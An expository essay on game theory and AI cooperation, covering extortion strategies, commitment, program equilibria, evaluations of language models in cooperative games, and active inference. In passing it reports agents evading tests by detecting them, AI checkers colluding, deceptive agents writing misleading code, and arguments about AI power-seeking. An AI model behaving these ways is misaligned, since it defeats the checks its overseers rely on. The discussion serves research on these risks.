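Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that some simple strategies can force an opponent to accept an unfair share, even if the player remembers only the last round. For three decades after Axelrod's tournaments, researchers had generally assumed that no simple strategy could do this.

A player's surplus is what it earns above the 1 point each player gets for mutual defection. With one of Press and Dyson's example strategies, a player such as the organ restorer can make her average surplus three times her neighbour's, whatever he does. The table shows how likely she must be to cooperate after each result.

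| Last round | Her surplus | His surplus | Hers minus three times his | Her chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 22/26 |
| Only she cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 13/26 |
| Only he cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If she has just cooperated, her chance of cooperating again is 1 plus 1/26 of the value in the fourth column. If she has just defected, her chance of cooperating is 1/26 of that value. The fourth column therefore determines how much her tendency to cooperate changes from one round to the next. Because that tendency stays between 0 and 1, the changes must average zero over a long game. The fourth column must then average zero too, so her average surplus is three times his. He can't change this ratio by remembering more of the past or by varying his play.

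Suppose he gives in and always cooperates. She cooperates with probability 22/26 after a round in which she cooperated and 7/26 after one in which she defected, so in the long run she cooperates in 7/11 of the rounds. He gets 3 points in those rounds and nothing in the others, an average of 21/11, or about 1.91. She gets 3 in those rounds and 5 in the rest, an average of 41/11, or about 3.73. Press and Dyson give the same figures, and her surplus of 2.73 is three times his 0.91.

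Full cooperation is still his best response. He can raise his own score only by raising hers three times as much, and if he always defects, he scores 1. Press and Dyson call a player "evolutionary" if he adjusts his strategy to raise his own score without considering that she might have a strategy of her own. In their simulations, such players always ended up cooperating fully with an extortioner, though they did not prove that this must happen.

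A player who realizes that an extortioner could change her strategy can refuse to cooperate, at some loss to himself, in the hope that she will ask for less. This turns the game into an ultimatum game, and he will fail if she has fixed her strategy and, in Press and Dyson's phrase, "gone to lunch". Her advantage comes from commitment, so being completely predictable does her no harm. An extortioner therefore benefits from having a clear strategy, just as a tit-for-tat player does. There is a limit to how much she can usefully demand, because as the multiple she demands becomes very large, her score against a full cooperator approaches 4.33 and his approaches 1, which leaves him almost nothing to gain by cooperating.

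People often do refuse to give in to extortion. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched volunteers with either an extortionate or a generous opponent. The extortioners outscored every human they played, but they scored less than the generous opponents because people held back cooperation, even though they lost points by doing so. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports the opposite result for longer games in which people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them. The two findings are compatible if people resist mainly when they are angry at a person or think resistance might work, but neither experiment shows that they do.

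### When strategies spread by imitation

Two extortioners can't both get three times the other's surplus unless both surpluses are zero. Each therefore gets 1 point a round, the same as two players who always defect. This matters mainly if others copy successful strategies, because extortioners will then meet one another.

Suppose everyone in a large population either extorts in this way or always cooperates, and everyone plays everyone else. An extortioner earns 3.73 from a cooperator but only 1 from another extortioner, while a cooperator earns 3 from another cooperator and 1.91 from an extortioner. Extortion spreads only until 4/9 of the population practises it. At that point everyone averages about 2.5, less than the 3 they would earn if everyone cooperated. This mixture would not last, because a newcomer who always defected would earn about 3.2.

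Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, simulated populations in which players imitate those who score well and occasionally try something new. Extortion was never the most common strategy in a large population, but it could help cooperation get started. In a population of defectors, an extortioner scores the same as everyone else, so extortioners can become common by chance. A strategy called win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates only if both players made the same move in the last round, has difficulty replacing unconditional defectors, but it can replace extortioners and then settle into steady cooperation.

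The strategies that do best in such populations can be more forgiving than tit for tat. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied generous strategies, which are the mirror image of extortion. Two generous players always cooperate with each other. If an opponent's defections bring the scores below the level of full cooperation, the generous player accepts a larger loss than the opponent, in a fixed ratio.

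Suppose a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 3, so each gets 2 per round when both cooperate. Suppose also that the ratio of the generous player's shortfall from 2 to the other player's is 1.5. Against someone who always defects, the generous player cooperates in 2/11 of the rounds. The defector wins the match, averaging 0.55 to the generous player's −0.18, and their shortfalls are 1.45 and 2.18. But in a population of 100 with 99 generous players, the defector still averages 0.55 while the others average 1.98, so they have no reason to copy the defector.

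A strategy of this type can be too generous to resist newcomers. Stewart and Plotkin proved that, when differences in score only weakly affect who copies whom, a generous strategy can resist every possible newcomer if and only if the ratio is at most (2N − 1)/(N + 1), where N is the population size. The limit is 1.25 for three players, 1.73 for ten and nearly 2 for a very large population. In their simulations, which allowed any strategy with a memory of one round, all but the smallest populations spent over 100 times longer near these robust generous strategies than chance would predict.

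### Where extortion survives

In a population of two, the defector in the last example scores 0.55 and the generous player scores −0.18, so anyone choosing whom to copy would copy the defector. Success in such a small group depends on being ahead of the others, and an extortioner never falls behind its opponent. With Hilbe and colleagues' parameters, selection favoured extortion only in populations of about ten or fewer. They also showed that win-stay, lose-shift always outscores extortion in direct competition if the population is larger than 1 plus the extortion factor, or more than four players for a factor of 3.

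A large population doesn't help if selection still depends on relative success within small groups. Clifton warns about one such case, in which developers select whichever agents do best relative to their opponents.

The other exception concerns two separate populations, such as hosts and the microbes that live inside them. Extortioners in one population then meet only members of the other, never each other. Their victims learn to cooperate fully, since that is the best response to extortion. But once the victims cooperate unconditionally, the extortioners would gain even more for a while by simply defecting, which would teach the victims to stop cooperating. Extortion therefore lasts only if the population that practises it is slow to change. When Hilbe and colleagues let the microbes adapt faster than their hosts, the hosts evolved to extort them and took more than 90% of the surplus on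 average. When both adapted at the same speed, neither could extort the other.

The opposite happened in the maze experiments by Harris and simonsdsuo, where the AI agent benefited from learning last. The human agent's policy was also fixed, but it contained no threat, whereas an extortioner's policy gives a faster learner a strong reason to learn to submit.

Cooperation also depends on conditions that the players do not control. In simulations from *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies* (Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami, 2010), populations evolved to cooperate or defect depending on how often strategies mutated, how quickly new players replaced old ones, and how much the players remembered.

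### The argument from biomass

A more ambitious argument is that evolution as a whole has favoured cooperation over power-seeking. It uses biomass, the total mass of a kind of living thing, as a rough measure of power, because biomass reflects how much matter the organisms control. Plants, bacteria and fungi make up nearly all biomass, but the argument excludes them as too slow or too simple to control their matter in the relevant sense. Among animals, humans and social insects such as ants and termites then stand out. Social insects are only about 2% of insect species but, by some estimates, more than half of insect biomass.

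Ants don't plan, but like humans they cooperate in groups of thousands or millions, which sets both apart from similar species. Humans also cooperate across generations by passing on language and technical knowledge. According to this argument, if selection rewards this ability to cooperate more than it rewards seeking power, future intelligent systems may mainly cooperate, and the usual reasons for expecting them to seize power may not hold.

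The measure is poorly suited to this purpose. Cattle, pigs and other livestock together weigh far more than all wild land mammals, yet they have very little power in the ordinary sense. They are numerous because they are useful to a more powerful species. Livestock have succeeded by the standard of selection even though they fare badly by almost any standard they might choose for themselves.

A second difficulty is that cooperation inside a group often helps it compete with outsiders. Cells, tribes and ant colonies all have boundaries, and their members cooperate partly because the group has to survive predators and rival groups. Ant colonies fight wars with their neighbours, and human armies depend on discipline and trust. So the same evidence also fits the claim that selection favours groups that are good at gaining power together. The fact that a group's members treat one another well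 gives outsiders little reason to feel safe.

Symbiosis is a partial answer, since it involves cooperation between different species. The truces in the trenches likewise involved cooperation between enemy armies. But the simulated hosts and microbes show that two species can cooperate steadily while one takes nearly all the gains, so we would need to know how a partnership divides the gains before counting it as evidence against power-seeking.

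The argument also needs a clearer definition of cooperation. If cooperating means helping anyone do anything, cooperative agents will help aggressors as readily as anyone else. Axelrod's results suggest that selection rewards cooperation only where enough agents can recognize defectors and make them worse off. In a population that always cooperates, a defector earns 5 points a round, and other agents soon imitate it.

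Finally, evolution proceeds by small changes and may never have reached designs that would do better. No animal has wheels, but that does not show that wheels are inefficient. Engineers can build things that natural selection would not have found, which may include agents that plan to gain power much more effectively than any animal.

### What spreads and what an agent would choose

Selection and rational choice favor strategies for different reasons. Under selection, a strategy spreads if its users do better than others across all the encounters they actually have, including those with copies of themselves, even if nobody understands why it works. A rational agent chooses what it expects to be best for its own goals against the particular agents it faces, and it may not care how its strategy would do if everyone copied it.

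The best strategy for a rational individual can differ sharply from the strategies that do well in a population. In the prisoner's dilemma, a rational player defects every time against someone who always cooperates. If two players know each other to be rational and play exactly 200 rounds, both defect throughout, although a population of simple reciprocators would earn three times as much in the same game. Extortion does badly in large populations because extortioners meet each other, but a single agent need not give it up for that reason if all its opponents are evolutionary players.

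Selection still affects what a rational agent should do, because it determines which other agents it will meet. In a population of robustly generous players, even a selfish newcomer can't do better than to cooperate fully. To that extent, cooperation is an instrumental goal that agents with many different final goals would share.

They would share it only as long as their partners can stay in the game. Players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can hurt each other but can't remove each other, and all the reasons for cooperating depend on their being unable to do so. With w = 0.9, cooperating with someone who plays tit for tat is worth 30 points in total. Suppose the organ restorer could defect once, collect her 5 points and drive her neighbour away for good. She would then have the van to herself for an expected nine more weeks, and she would gain if that was worth more than about 2.8 points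 a week.

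## When it pays an agent to be predictable

Reciprocity depends on meeting again, but an agent can also gain in a single encounter if others can predict what it will do. Suppose the organ restorer's neighbour knows that she always books the van for Sunday. He books Saturday, and they avoid a quarrel. If he knows that she keeps promises, he can lend her the van on his own day if she promises to return it by noon. If he knows that she carries out threats, and she threatens to sell her share of the van the next time he leaves it full of dog hair, he cleans it and she never has to sell. In all three cases she benefits because he predicts her behaviour correctly, even when that behaviour is unkind, as with the threat. Axelrod valued clarity in a strategy for the same reason.

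### Actions, outcomes and goals

People may be able to forecast some things about an agent but not others. A weak chess player facing a grandmaster knows her goal and can be nearly sure of the outcome, but he can't forecast her next move. If he could, he would play as well as she does. A burglar watching a night guard who walks the same route every hour can forecast the guard's actions without knowing anything about the guard's goals.

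To avoid a clash over the van, the neighbour needs to predict an action, the day she will book. Knowing that her goal is to restore an organ doesn't help him, since she could do that on either day. Her promise concerns an outcome, the van's return by noon, and he doesn't care which road she takes. Legible goals, which others can work out from what they know of the agent, help most in unforeseen situations where nobody has seen how the agent behaves. An enemy can also use them to decide what to threaten. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* lists transparency, credibility, trustworthiness and exploitability as separate properties for researchers to study, without claiming that any is desirable in itself.

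An agent may lose out if others can't predict what it will do, even when it means no harm. Conitzer's *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us* gives an example set in a car park. One driver is waiting for a space and blocking a second driver, who wants to get past. If the first driver stays put, he gets a payoff of 3 and the second gets 0. If he moves aside, the second can either drive past, which gives them 4 and 1, or steal the space, which gives them 0 and 3. If the first driver expects a theft, he stays put and the second gets 0. A second driver who only wanted to get past would have got 1 if the first had been able to predict that.

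### Gauthier's argument

Both players in a prisoner's dilemma need to be predictable, whereas in the car park only the second driver does. The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that a rational person can have reason to become cooperative even if she plays each dilemma only once. He compared two dispositions. A defector always does what is best for itself, given what the other player does. A conditional cooperator cooperates with anyone it expects to cooperate in return, and defects against everyone else. A player gets 1 for exploiting a cooperator, 2/3 for mutual cooperation, 1/3 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector.

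Let r be the share of conditional cooperators in the population. Let p be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that one of them fails to detect a defector, who exploits it. In all other cases both players defect and get 1/3. A conditional cooperator therefore gets 1/3 more than this with probability rp, when it meets one of its own kind and they recognise each other, and 1/3 less with probability (1 − r)q, when a defector deceives it. A defector gets 2/3 more with probability rq. Their expected payoffs are

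Conditional cooperator: 1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3

Defector: 1/3 + 2rq/3

The first is larger if rp is greater than (1 − r)q + 2rq, which equals (1 + r)q. Conditional cooperation therefore pays if

p/q > (1 + r)/r

Conditional cooperation is advantageous only if conditional cooperators are sufficiently more likely to recognise each other when they meet (p) than to be exploited when they meet a defector (q). If half the population are conditional cooperators, p must be more than 3 times q. If only a tenth are, p must be more than 11 times q, because there are few partners to find and many defectors to avoid. Even when nearly everyone is a conditional cooperator, p must be more than twice q. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, the disposition is advantageous only if more than a fifth of the population already has it.

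Agents can't simply choose a good ratio of p to q. An agent that becomes more suspicious lowers q, but it also lowers p by turning away more honest partners. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, discussed the limits on these values and allowed for accidents in which one conditional cooperator exploits another. Such accidents slightly strengthen Gauthier's case under his payoffs, because the two players get 1 and 0, an average of 1/2, instead of the 1/3 each would get if both had misjudged the other.

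Franssen's more serious objection is that the argument may apply only to a single agent joining a population of simple rule-followers. Such an agent can treat r as a fact about its surroundings. If the other agents are also choosing dispositions, r depends on all their choices, and each agent has to predict the others' choices before making its own.

### Why not just appear cooperative?

The main objection to Gauthier is that the rewards go to agents that look like conditional cooperators, whether or not they are. If conditional cooperators mistake a skilled impostor for one of their own as often as they recognise each other, then p equals q and the ratio is 1, which is too low at any value of r. Gauthier replied that people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, though not with certainty. That may be true of people who have known each other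 for years, but it is less obviously true of an artificial agent, which might imitate honesty without showing any of the signs that give human liars away.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) considers players that submit programs to act for them, where each program receives some information about the other. A player has undetectable deviations if it can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action the player likes. The paper proves that if both players can do this and neither randomises, the stable outcomes are exactly those of the ordinary game, so both defect in a single prisoner's dilemma. The amount of information the programs exchange doesn't matter if none of it constrains what they will do.

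Testing an agent has the same weakness, because a program that can tell a test from a real encounter can pass every test and then defect. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing deters opportunism only if the agent can't tell the difference.

### Commitment

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling studied how people make their promises and threats believable. He imagined a kidnapper who would like to release his victim but fears that the victim will identify him. The victim would gladly promise to keep quiet, but would have no reason to keep the promise once free. Schelling suggested that the victim give the kidnapper material for blackmail, by confessing to something disgraceful or doing it in front of him. He also remarked that being open to lawsuits is useful to a corporation, because lenders can then rely on its promises. The right to make contracts,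 which Salib and Goldstein would give to AIs, is useful to its holder for the same reason.

A commitment is a binding restriction on an agent's own future choices that others can observe and believe. Suppose the organ restorer signs a contract to pay a friend 3 if she takes the van on a Sunday, and shows the contract to her neighbour. Sunday is now worth −2 to her instead of 1, so he can be sure she will book Saturday. His best response is to take Sunday, and she gets 2 without paying anyone.

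Single-agent results such as Tarsney's suggest that she should be reluctant to make one of her own options worse. She gains from doing so because her neighbour sees what she has given up and acts differently. An agent that others watch therefore has an instrumental reason to keep its options open and a conflicting one to close some of them in public, perhaps even by altering its own goals.

Two agents that want to commit to cooperating may each be afraid to go first. Conitzer describes how they can commit in small steps, in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The first agent binds itself to cooperate with a probability of 40%. If the second does nothing in return, the first will defect the remaining 60% of the time, and the second can get at most 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8. The second would get 2 from full cooperation, so it makes the same commitment. They then take turns committing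 40% of whatever probability is left. The first step has to be smaller than 50%, because otherwise the second agent would do at least as well by committing to nothing.

### Programs that read each other

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that reads the other program's source code and then chooses an action. A set of programs is a program equilibrium if no player can gain by submitting a different one. The study of such games is now called open-source game theory.

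One simple program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, they both cooperate. If one player switches to a different program, the other's CliqueBot defects, so the player who switched gets at most the payoff for mutual defection. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, which would be impossible if the programs couldn't read each other.

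CliqueBot is fragile because it compares the text of programs and ignores their behavior. If two developers write the same program but one adds a comment or renames a variable, their programs will defect against each other.

Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more robust program, which only needs to be able to run its opponent's code, however that code is written. With a small probability ε it cooperates without simulating anything. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs play each other, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on. With ε = 0.05, the chain ends after about 20 levels on average, when one of the simulated programs cooperates without simulating further and all the others copy it. Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's cooperates only 5% of the time, so with Conitzer's payoffs the defector gets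 1.1 on average, compared with 2 for cooperating.

The original design runs into problems with more than two players. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a version in which the programs share a source of random numbers and each simulates the others only at earlier steps, so the chain of simulations must end. These programs can sustain any outcome that gives every player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Without shared random numbers, they can sustain only some of those outcomes.

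Another approach uses proofs. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches for a proof, no longer than k symbols, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit it, provided that its proof system proves only true statements. When two copies meet, each will cooperate only if it can first prove that the other will. In 2022, Critch, Dennis and Russell showed that for large enough k both searches succeed. Their result relies on a version of Löb's theorem, according to which a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. DupocBot's code guarantees that if there is a short proof that it cooperates with its copy, it does cooperate, so the theorem implies that such a proof exists.

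Programs designed to cooperate can still fail to reach mutual cooperation. CupodBot cooperates by default and defects only if it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Duclaux and colleagues proved that when it plays DupocBot, CupodBot cooperates and DupocBot defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in one program gives the other, so the two must take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

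Real agents will rarely be able to read each other completely, so Duclaux and colleagues gave eight programs only partial information about their opponents. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removed. Each program cooperated if it was confident enough that the opponent was one it would cooperate with. The table shows the lowest transparency at which an equilibrium with full cooperation existed. In one set of tests, programs looked alike if they behaved alike, and in the other, if their code was similar.

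| Confidence a program needs before it cooperates | Signals based on behavior | Signals based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14% | 7% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

At a required confidence of 80%, with signals based on behavior, every equilibrium at 47% transparency was mutual defection. At 48%, a cooperative equilibrium appeared, and in simulations where successful programs spread, every population reached it. The exact figures depend on the choice of programs and on an unproved assumption about two of the pairings. Under the opposite assumption, cooperation still emerges at high transparency, but without a single threshold. Transparency does not guarantee cooperation, because mutual defection remains an equilibrium even at full transparency.

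Duclaux and colleagues worry about this cooperation because AI systems that people assign to check one another could use the same transparency to collude.

### Tests with language models

Language models can read and write programs, so researchers can now test whether these ideas work outside proofs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first asked models to read 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate throughout ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced all the meaningful names in the code with random ones. This task is easier than predicting a program that reads its opponent's code and reacts to it.

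Agents built on the model Kimi K2 then wrote programs to play each other. Each agent wrote ten versions of its program, and before writing each version after the first, it could read the opponent's previous one. Some agents were told only to maximize their score, some were also told to avoid deception, and some were allowed to deceive. The deceptive agents tried to exploit opponents more often and sometimes wrote misleading code, but they did not substantially outscore the agents they met. In simulated selection among the three types, either the deceptive agents or those told to avoid deception could take over in the prisoner's dilemma. In a more complicated game, in which two players collect coins on a grid, the pure score-maximizers took over.

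These results are only weak evidence for program equilibrium, because each program played ten rounds and could cooperate through ordinary reciprocity. The programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first version and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simple variants of tit for tat.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models nearly always defected in single encounters. They then offered six models several ways to make cooperation worthwhile in four games. One was a mediator that players could let decide for them. In a prisoner's dilemma, a good mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Another was a contract that made players pay each other for certain actions. Both mechanisms make future behavior visible in advance and binding.

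| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain from cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| New partners each round, with a record of past play | 23–32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Contract | 80% |

When the researchers simulated populations in which the more successful models spread, the share rose to nearly 100% with mediators and contracts, and fell to 2% with no arrangement. The models usually explained their choices by their own interests, so using commitments did not require altruism. But they almost never gave the legibility of their own strategy as a reason. They used commitment devices offered to them, which is weaker than seeking to be predictable on their own initiative.

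If two agents reason alike, each can also predict the other by treating its own choice as evidence of what the other will do. Suppose both players in a prisoner's dilemma with Conitzer's payoffs were going to defect, and one considers cooperating. If there is a probability b that the other would switch too, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2b and defecting has a payoff of 1, so cooperating is better when b is above 1/2. Many decision theorists reject this reasoning because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar they were to their opponent in a single game with these payoffs. Six of the models went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%, and most of the change occurred by 60–80% similarity.

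Some models cooperated without real evidence of similarity. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated at high similarity scores when the scores supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly ignored such scores, but at a score of 100%, one still cooperated about a quarter of the time and the other about two-thirds. An impostor could exploit such models with a meaningless number, which is the problem critics raised against Gauthier.

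The Cooperative AI Foundation doubts that we can learn much about advanced agents from toy games. The prisoner's dilemma is probably in models' training data, small changes in wording affect their responses, and they may detect that they are being tested.

### The value of being unpredictable

In a constant-sum game, an agent loses whatever its opponent gains by predicting it better. Suppose a fox chases a hare, which can run to a nearby burrow or a distant hedge. If the fox heads for the wrong place, the hare escapes. If the fox heads for the right one, the hare escapes half the time at the burrow and never at the hedge. If the hare always ran to the burrow, a fox that predicted this would catch it half the time. The hare does better if it sometimes runs to the hedge, even though the hedge is less safe. If it chooses at random, with a two-thirds chance of the burrow and a one-third chance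 of the hedge, it escapes two-thirds of the time wherever the fox goes.

The fox gains nothing by knowing these odds. Likewise, a player in matching pennies who tosses a fair coin loses nothing by saying so. So a predictable strategy and an obvious goal don't hurt a player in a constant-sum game, as long as nobody can forecast its next action.

Many animals flee erratically. Some moths fly in loops or dive when they hear a bat's sonar. The biologists Humphries and Driver called such evasion protean behavior, after Proteus, the Greek sea god who kept changing shape to avoid capture. The bat may know that the moth wants to live and will swerve, but not know which way it will turn.

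Conitzer describes a bet that lets a good forecaster make money from a predictable agent. A seller offers two boxes and lets the buyer open at most one of them, for $1. He has already put $3 in each box that he predicted the buyer would not choose. If he is right 75% of the time, the buyer finds money in only a quarter of the boxes she opens and loses an average of 25 cents. An agent that considers only what its choice can cause will buy anyway, since the money is already in place and at least one box has at least a 50% chance of containing $3. A buyer who chose by tossing a coin that the seller couldn't foresee would gain at least 50 cents on average, but Conitzer rules this out by assuming that the buyer cannot randomise.

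### Extortion and races to commit

Predictability can also hurt an agent when the players share some interests. Suppose the organ restorer would sell an old harmonium for anything above €200, and her neighbour would pay up to €500. Both gain from any price in between. If he knows her limit and she doesn't know his, he can offer €201 and she will accept. The human agent in the maze experiments was at a similar disadvantage, because its policy was fixed and the AI agent knew it.

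An agent that always gives in to believable threats invites more of them. In a cartoon in Conitzer's slides, one self-driving car asks another whether its passenger would take control and pull over if the first car followed too closely. The second car answers evasively, and the first takes this as a yes and orders it to move aside. An agent can avoid such threats without hiding how it will act, because others would gain nothing by threatening it if they could predict just as surely that it would never yield. Likewise, the organ restorer could let her neighbour know her limit if she had also committed to accept nothing below €350.

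But her neighbour could commit too. If he had already bound himself to pay no more than €250, they would lose the sale. Similarly, in Clifton's example, two agents each insist on 60% of a prize, and commitments that would each have worked alone are disastrous together. Each side therefore has a reason to commit first, possibly before thinking carefully about what to commit to. Daniel Kokotajlo called this the commitment races problem in 2019.

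In the van example, such a race can leave both players worse off on average. Suppose that if neither commits in advance, they toss a coin for Saturday, which gives each an average of 1.5. If only one commits to Saturday, that player gets 2 and the other gets 1. If both commit before learning what the other has done, they clash and get 0. When one player commits with probability c, the other gets an average of 2(1 − c) by committing and c + 1.5(1 − c) by waiting. These are equal when c is 1/3. At this equilibrium, each player commits a third of the time, they clash one time in nine, and each gets an average of 1.33, less than the 1.5 they would get if both waited for the coin toss.

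Being good at reading others doesn't protect an agent in such a race. If he knows she will discover his commitment in time and respond sensibly, he can safely commit to Saturday. She would be better off if he thought she never checked her messages, because people have no reason to threaten someone who can't receive the threat.

Players could avoid this problem by submitting programs that read each other. Both could submit a program that follows the result of a public coin toss if the other program is identical and books Saturday if it isn't. Each then gets 1.5 on average, and anyone who submits a different program gets at most 1. As with CliqueBot, the players would have to agree on the program's text, and do so before either had made an irreversible commitment.

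### How much others must be able to see

An agent can benefit without being perfectly predictable. If the neighbour expects the organ restorer to book Saturday and is right with probability a, he gets an average of a by taking Sunday and 2(1 − a) by insisting on Saturday, so he gives way if a is more than 2/3. The driver in front gets 3 by staying put. Moving aside gets him 4 if the other driver is honest and nothing otherwise, so he needs to be more than 3/4 sure of that honesty. Threats can work at much lower probabilities. If cleaning the van lowers the neighbour's payoff by 1 and losing her share of it would lower it by 10, he will clean it if he thinks she is more than 1/10 likely to carry out her threat. A powerful agent may find it easier to frighten others than to win their trust, because people will avoid a terrible outcome even when they think it unlikely.

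In all these cases, only one side needs to be readable, and the agent's final goal makes no difference. The neighbour would gain as much from a reputation for keeping promises as the organ restorer would. Predictability is therefore a convergent instrumental goal in games of coordination, trust and deterrence, once others' forecasts are accurate enough to change what they do. In a single prisoner's dilemma, predictability helps only if both players can read each other well enough to tell conditional cooperators from impostors. With Gauthier's payoffs, an agent that cooperates predictably while p is less than twice q does worse than a defector, however many others cooperate. In constant-sum games, an agent never benefits from its opponent knowing its next action, however transparent the players are.

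Most agents play several of these games at once, often with the same partner. The neighbour shares a van with the organ restorer, but he may also be bidding against her at an auction. She wants him to be able to predict that she will return the van, but not how much she will bid. An agent with almost any final goal would therefore want to control what others can predict about it. But an agent that can choose what to reveal may also be able to fake it, so a partner has reason to trust it less than an agent that can't hide anything.

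## Making the surroundings predictable by conforming or by controlling

The organ restorer can gain when her neighbour predicts her behavior correctly, and she also gains when she can predict his. Whatever an agent's final goal, it can plan further ahead if it knows what its surroundings will do. In an online debate about power-seeking, a defender of active inference, a theory from neuroscience, went further and argued that the basic convergent goal is to make oneself and one's surroundings predictable, and that power is only one good way to do that. A balanced system whose parts keep one another in check might be just as predictable. If so, agents with very different final goals might settle for a stable arrangement among equals.

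### How active inference works

In active inference, an agent has a model of what causes its sensations, including expectations about what it will sense next. *A World unto Itself* (2019) describes free energy as roughly the gap between what the agent expects or prefers to sense and what it senses. The agent can narrow this gap by revising its model or by acting. A man who expects to be warm but feels cold can conclude that the heating has failed, or he can put on a coat.

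To choose between plans, the agent compares their expected free energy. For each future step, *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) gives this as

G = −E[log P(o)] − I(s; o)

The agent follows the plan with the lowest total. Here o is an observation, and E is the average over the observations the plan might produce. P(o) is the probability of an observation under the agent's preferences, so wanting an observation counts as expecting it. The average of log P(o) is the plan's pragmatic value, which is high if the plan leads to preferred observations. I(s; o) is the plan's epistemic value, the amount the agent expects to learn from the observations about s, the hidden state of the world.

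Suppose the organ restorer can sit in a dark cellar or go to the church and try the organ, which is as likely to work as not. Her preferences assign a probability of 1/2 to hearing the organ play, 1/4 to finding it silent and 1/4 to darkness. With logarithms to base 2, the cellar has a G of 2, because she is sure to see darkness and learns nothing. The church scores 1 if the organ plays and 2 if it doesn't, an average of 1.5. Trying the organ also tells her whether it works, which is 1 bit of information, and subtracting this gives a G of 0.5. She goes to the church because its G is lower, although the cellar is more predictable.

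In practice, the epistemic term doesn't always encourage exploration. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) examined the version of the formula that has most influenced work with neural networks and found cases in which this term was strongly negative, so that maximizing it fails to make an agent explore.

### Conforming to what others expect

An agent can keep the agents around it predictable by doing what they expect. *The sense of should* (Theriault, Young and Barrett, 2021) uses this idea to explain social pressure. People often feel that they should behave as others expect, even when nobody would reward them for it or punish them for refusing.

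Suppose the neighbour expects to find the van in the yard, and the organ restorer leaves it in the street. He learns from the surprise, so his model of her changes and his behavior may change with it. He might start checking on her or take the van earlier. Unless she can foresee exactly how he will change, she now predicts him less well. Theriault and colleagues write this as a chain of proportional relationships:

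her error about him ∝ change in his behavior ∝ change in his model ∝ |her behavior − his forecast of it|

The paper argues that prediction errors use energy, because the brain has to process whatever it did not expect. An adult's brain uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest, mostly for signals between neurons. The paper also describes an experiment in which rats received electric shocks they couldn't escape. When a cue came before each shock, the rats developed half as many ulcers, and the ulcers were half the size.

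The rat findings show that unpredictability can be harmful, but not that conforming to others' expectations reduces it. The energy argument is also uncertain. Theriault and colleagues accept that doing a mental task hardly raises the brain's energy use, and they think most of the energy goes into building and revising the brain's model over a lifetime. They leave open exactly how prediction error relates to energy use, so we can't tell how much energy avoiding one surprise would save.

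The benefits grow when many people conform. Each gives up a little freedom and gains from everyone else's restraint, without anyone having to enforce the rules. But Theriault and colleagues suggest that people may also put up with an oppressive order, or even defend it, if it is predictable and their suffering is not intolerable. A person can also use the predictability of others to find the best moment to betray them. Theriault-Brown adds in a later popular essay, *Our brains use morality to save energy*, that these dynamics can motivate violence as well as bravery.

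Someone who always conformed would be taken advantage of, so people must weigh predictability against their other needs. They also have to learn what others expect, partly by violating those expectations and watching the reaction. A wish to reduce uncertainty can therefore be a reason to break a rule. *The epistemic value of conformity* (Tummolini and Pezzulo, 2021), a comment on the paper, agrees that this motive can help create spontaneous order but calls it intrinsically fragile.

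### Rewarding artificial agents for predictability

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *ELIGN*, tested a similar idea in simulated groups. Each agent saw only what was near it and learned a model f that predicted its next observation from its current observation o and its action a. It then received a bonus on top of its reward for the task:

bonus = −(1/n) × Σ ‖o′ − f(o, a)‖

Here o′ is the agent's next observation, and the sum runs over the n agents within its view, including itself. The bonus reaches its maximum of zero when every forecast is exact. An agent couldn't read its teammates' models, so for each teammate it applied its own model to the part of the scene that both could see.

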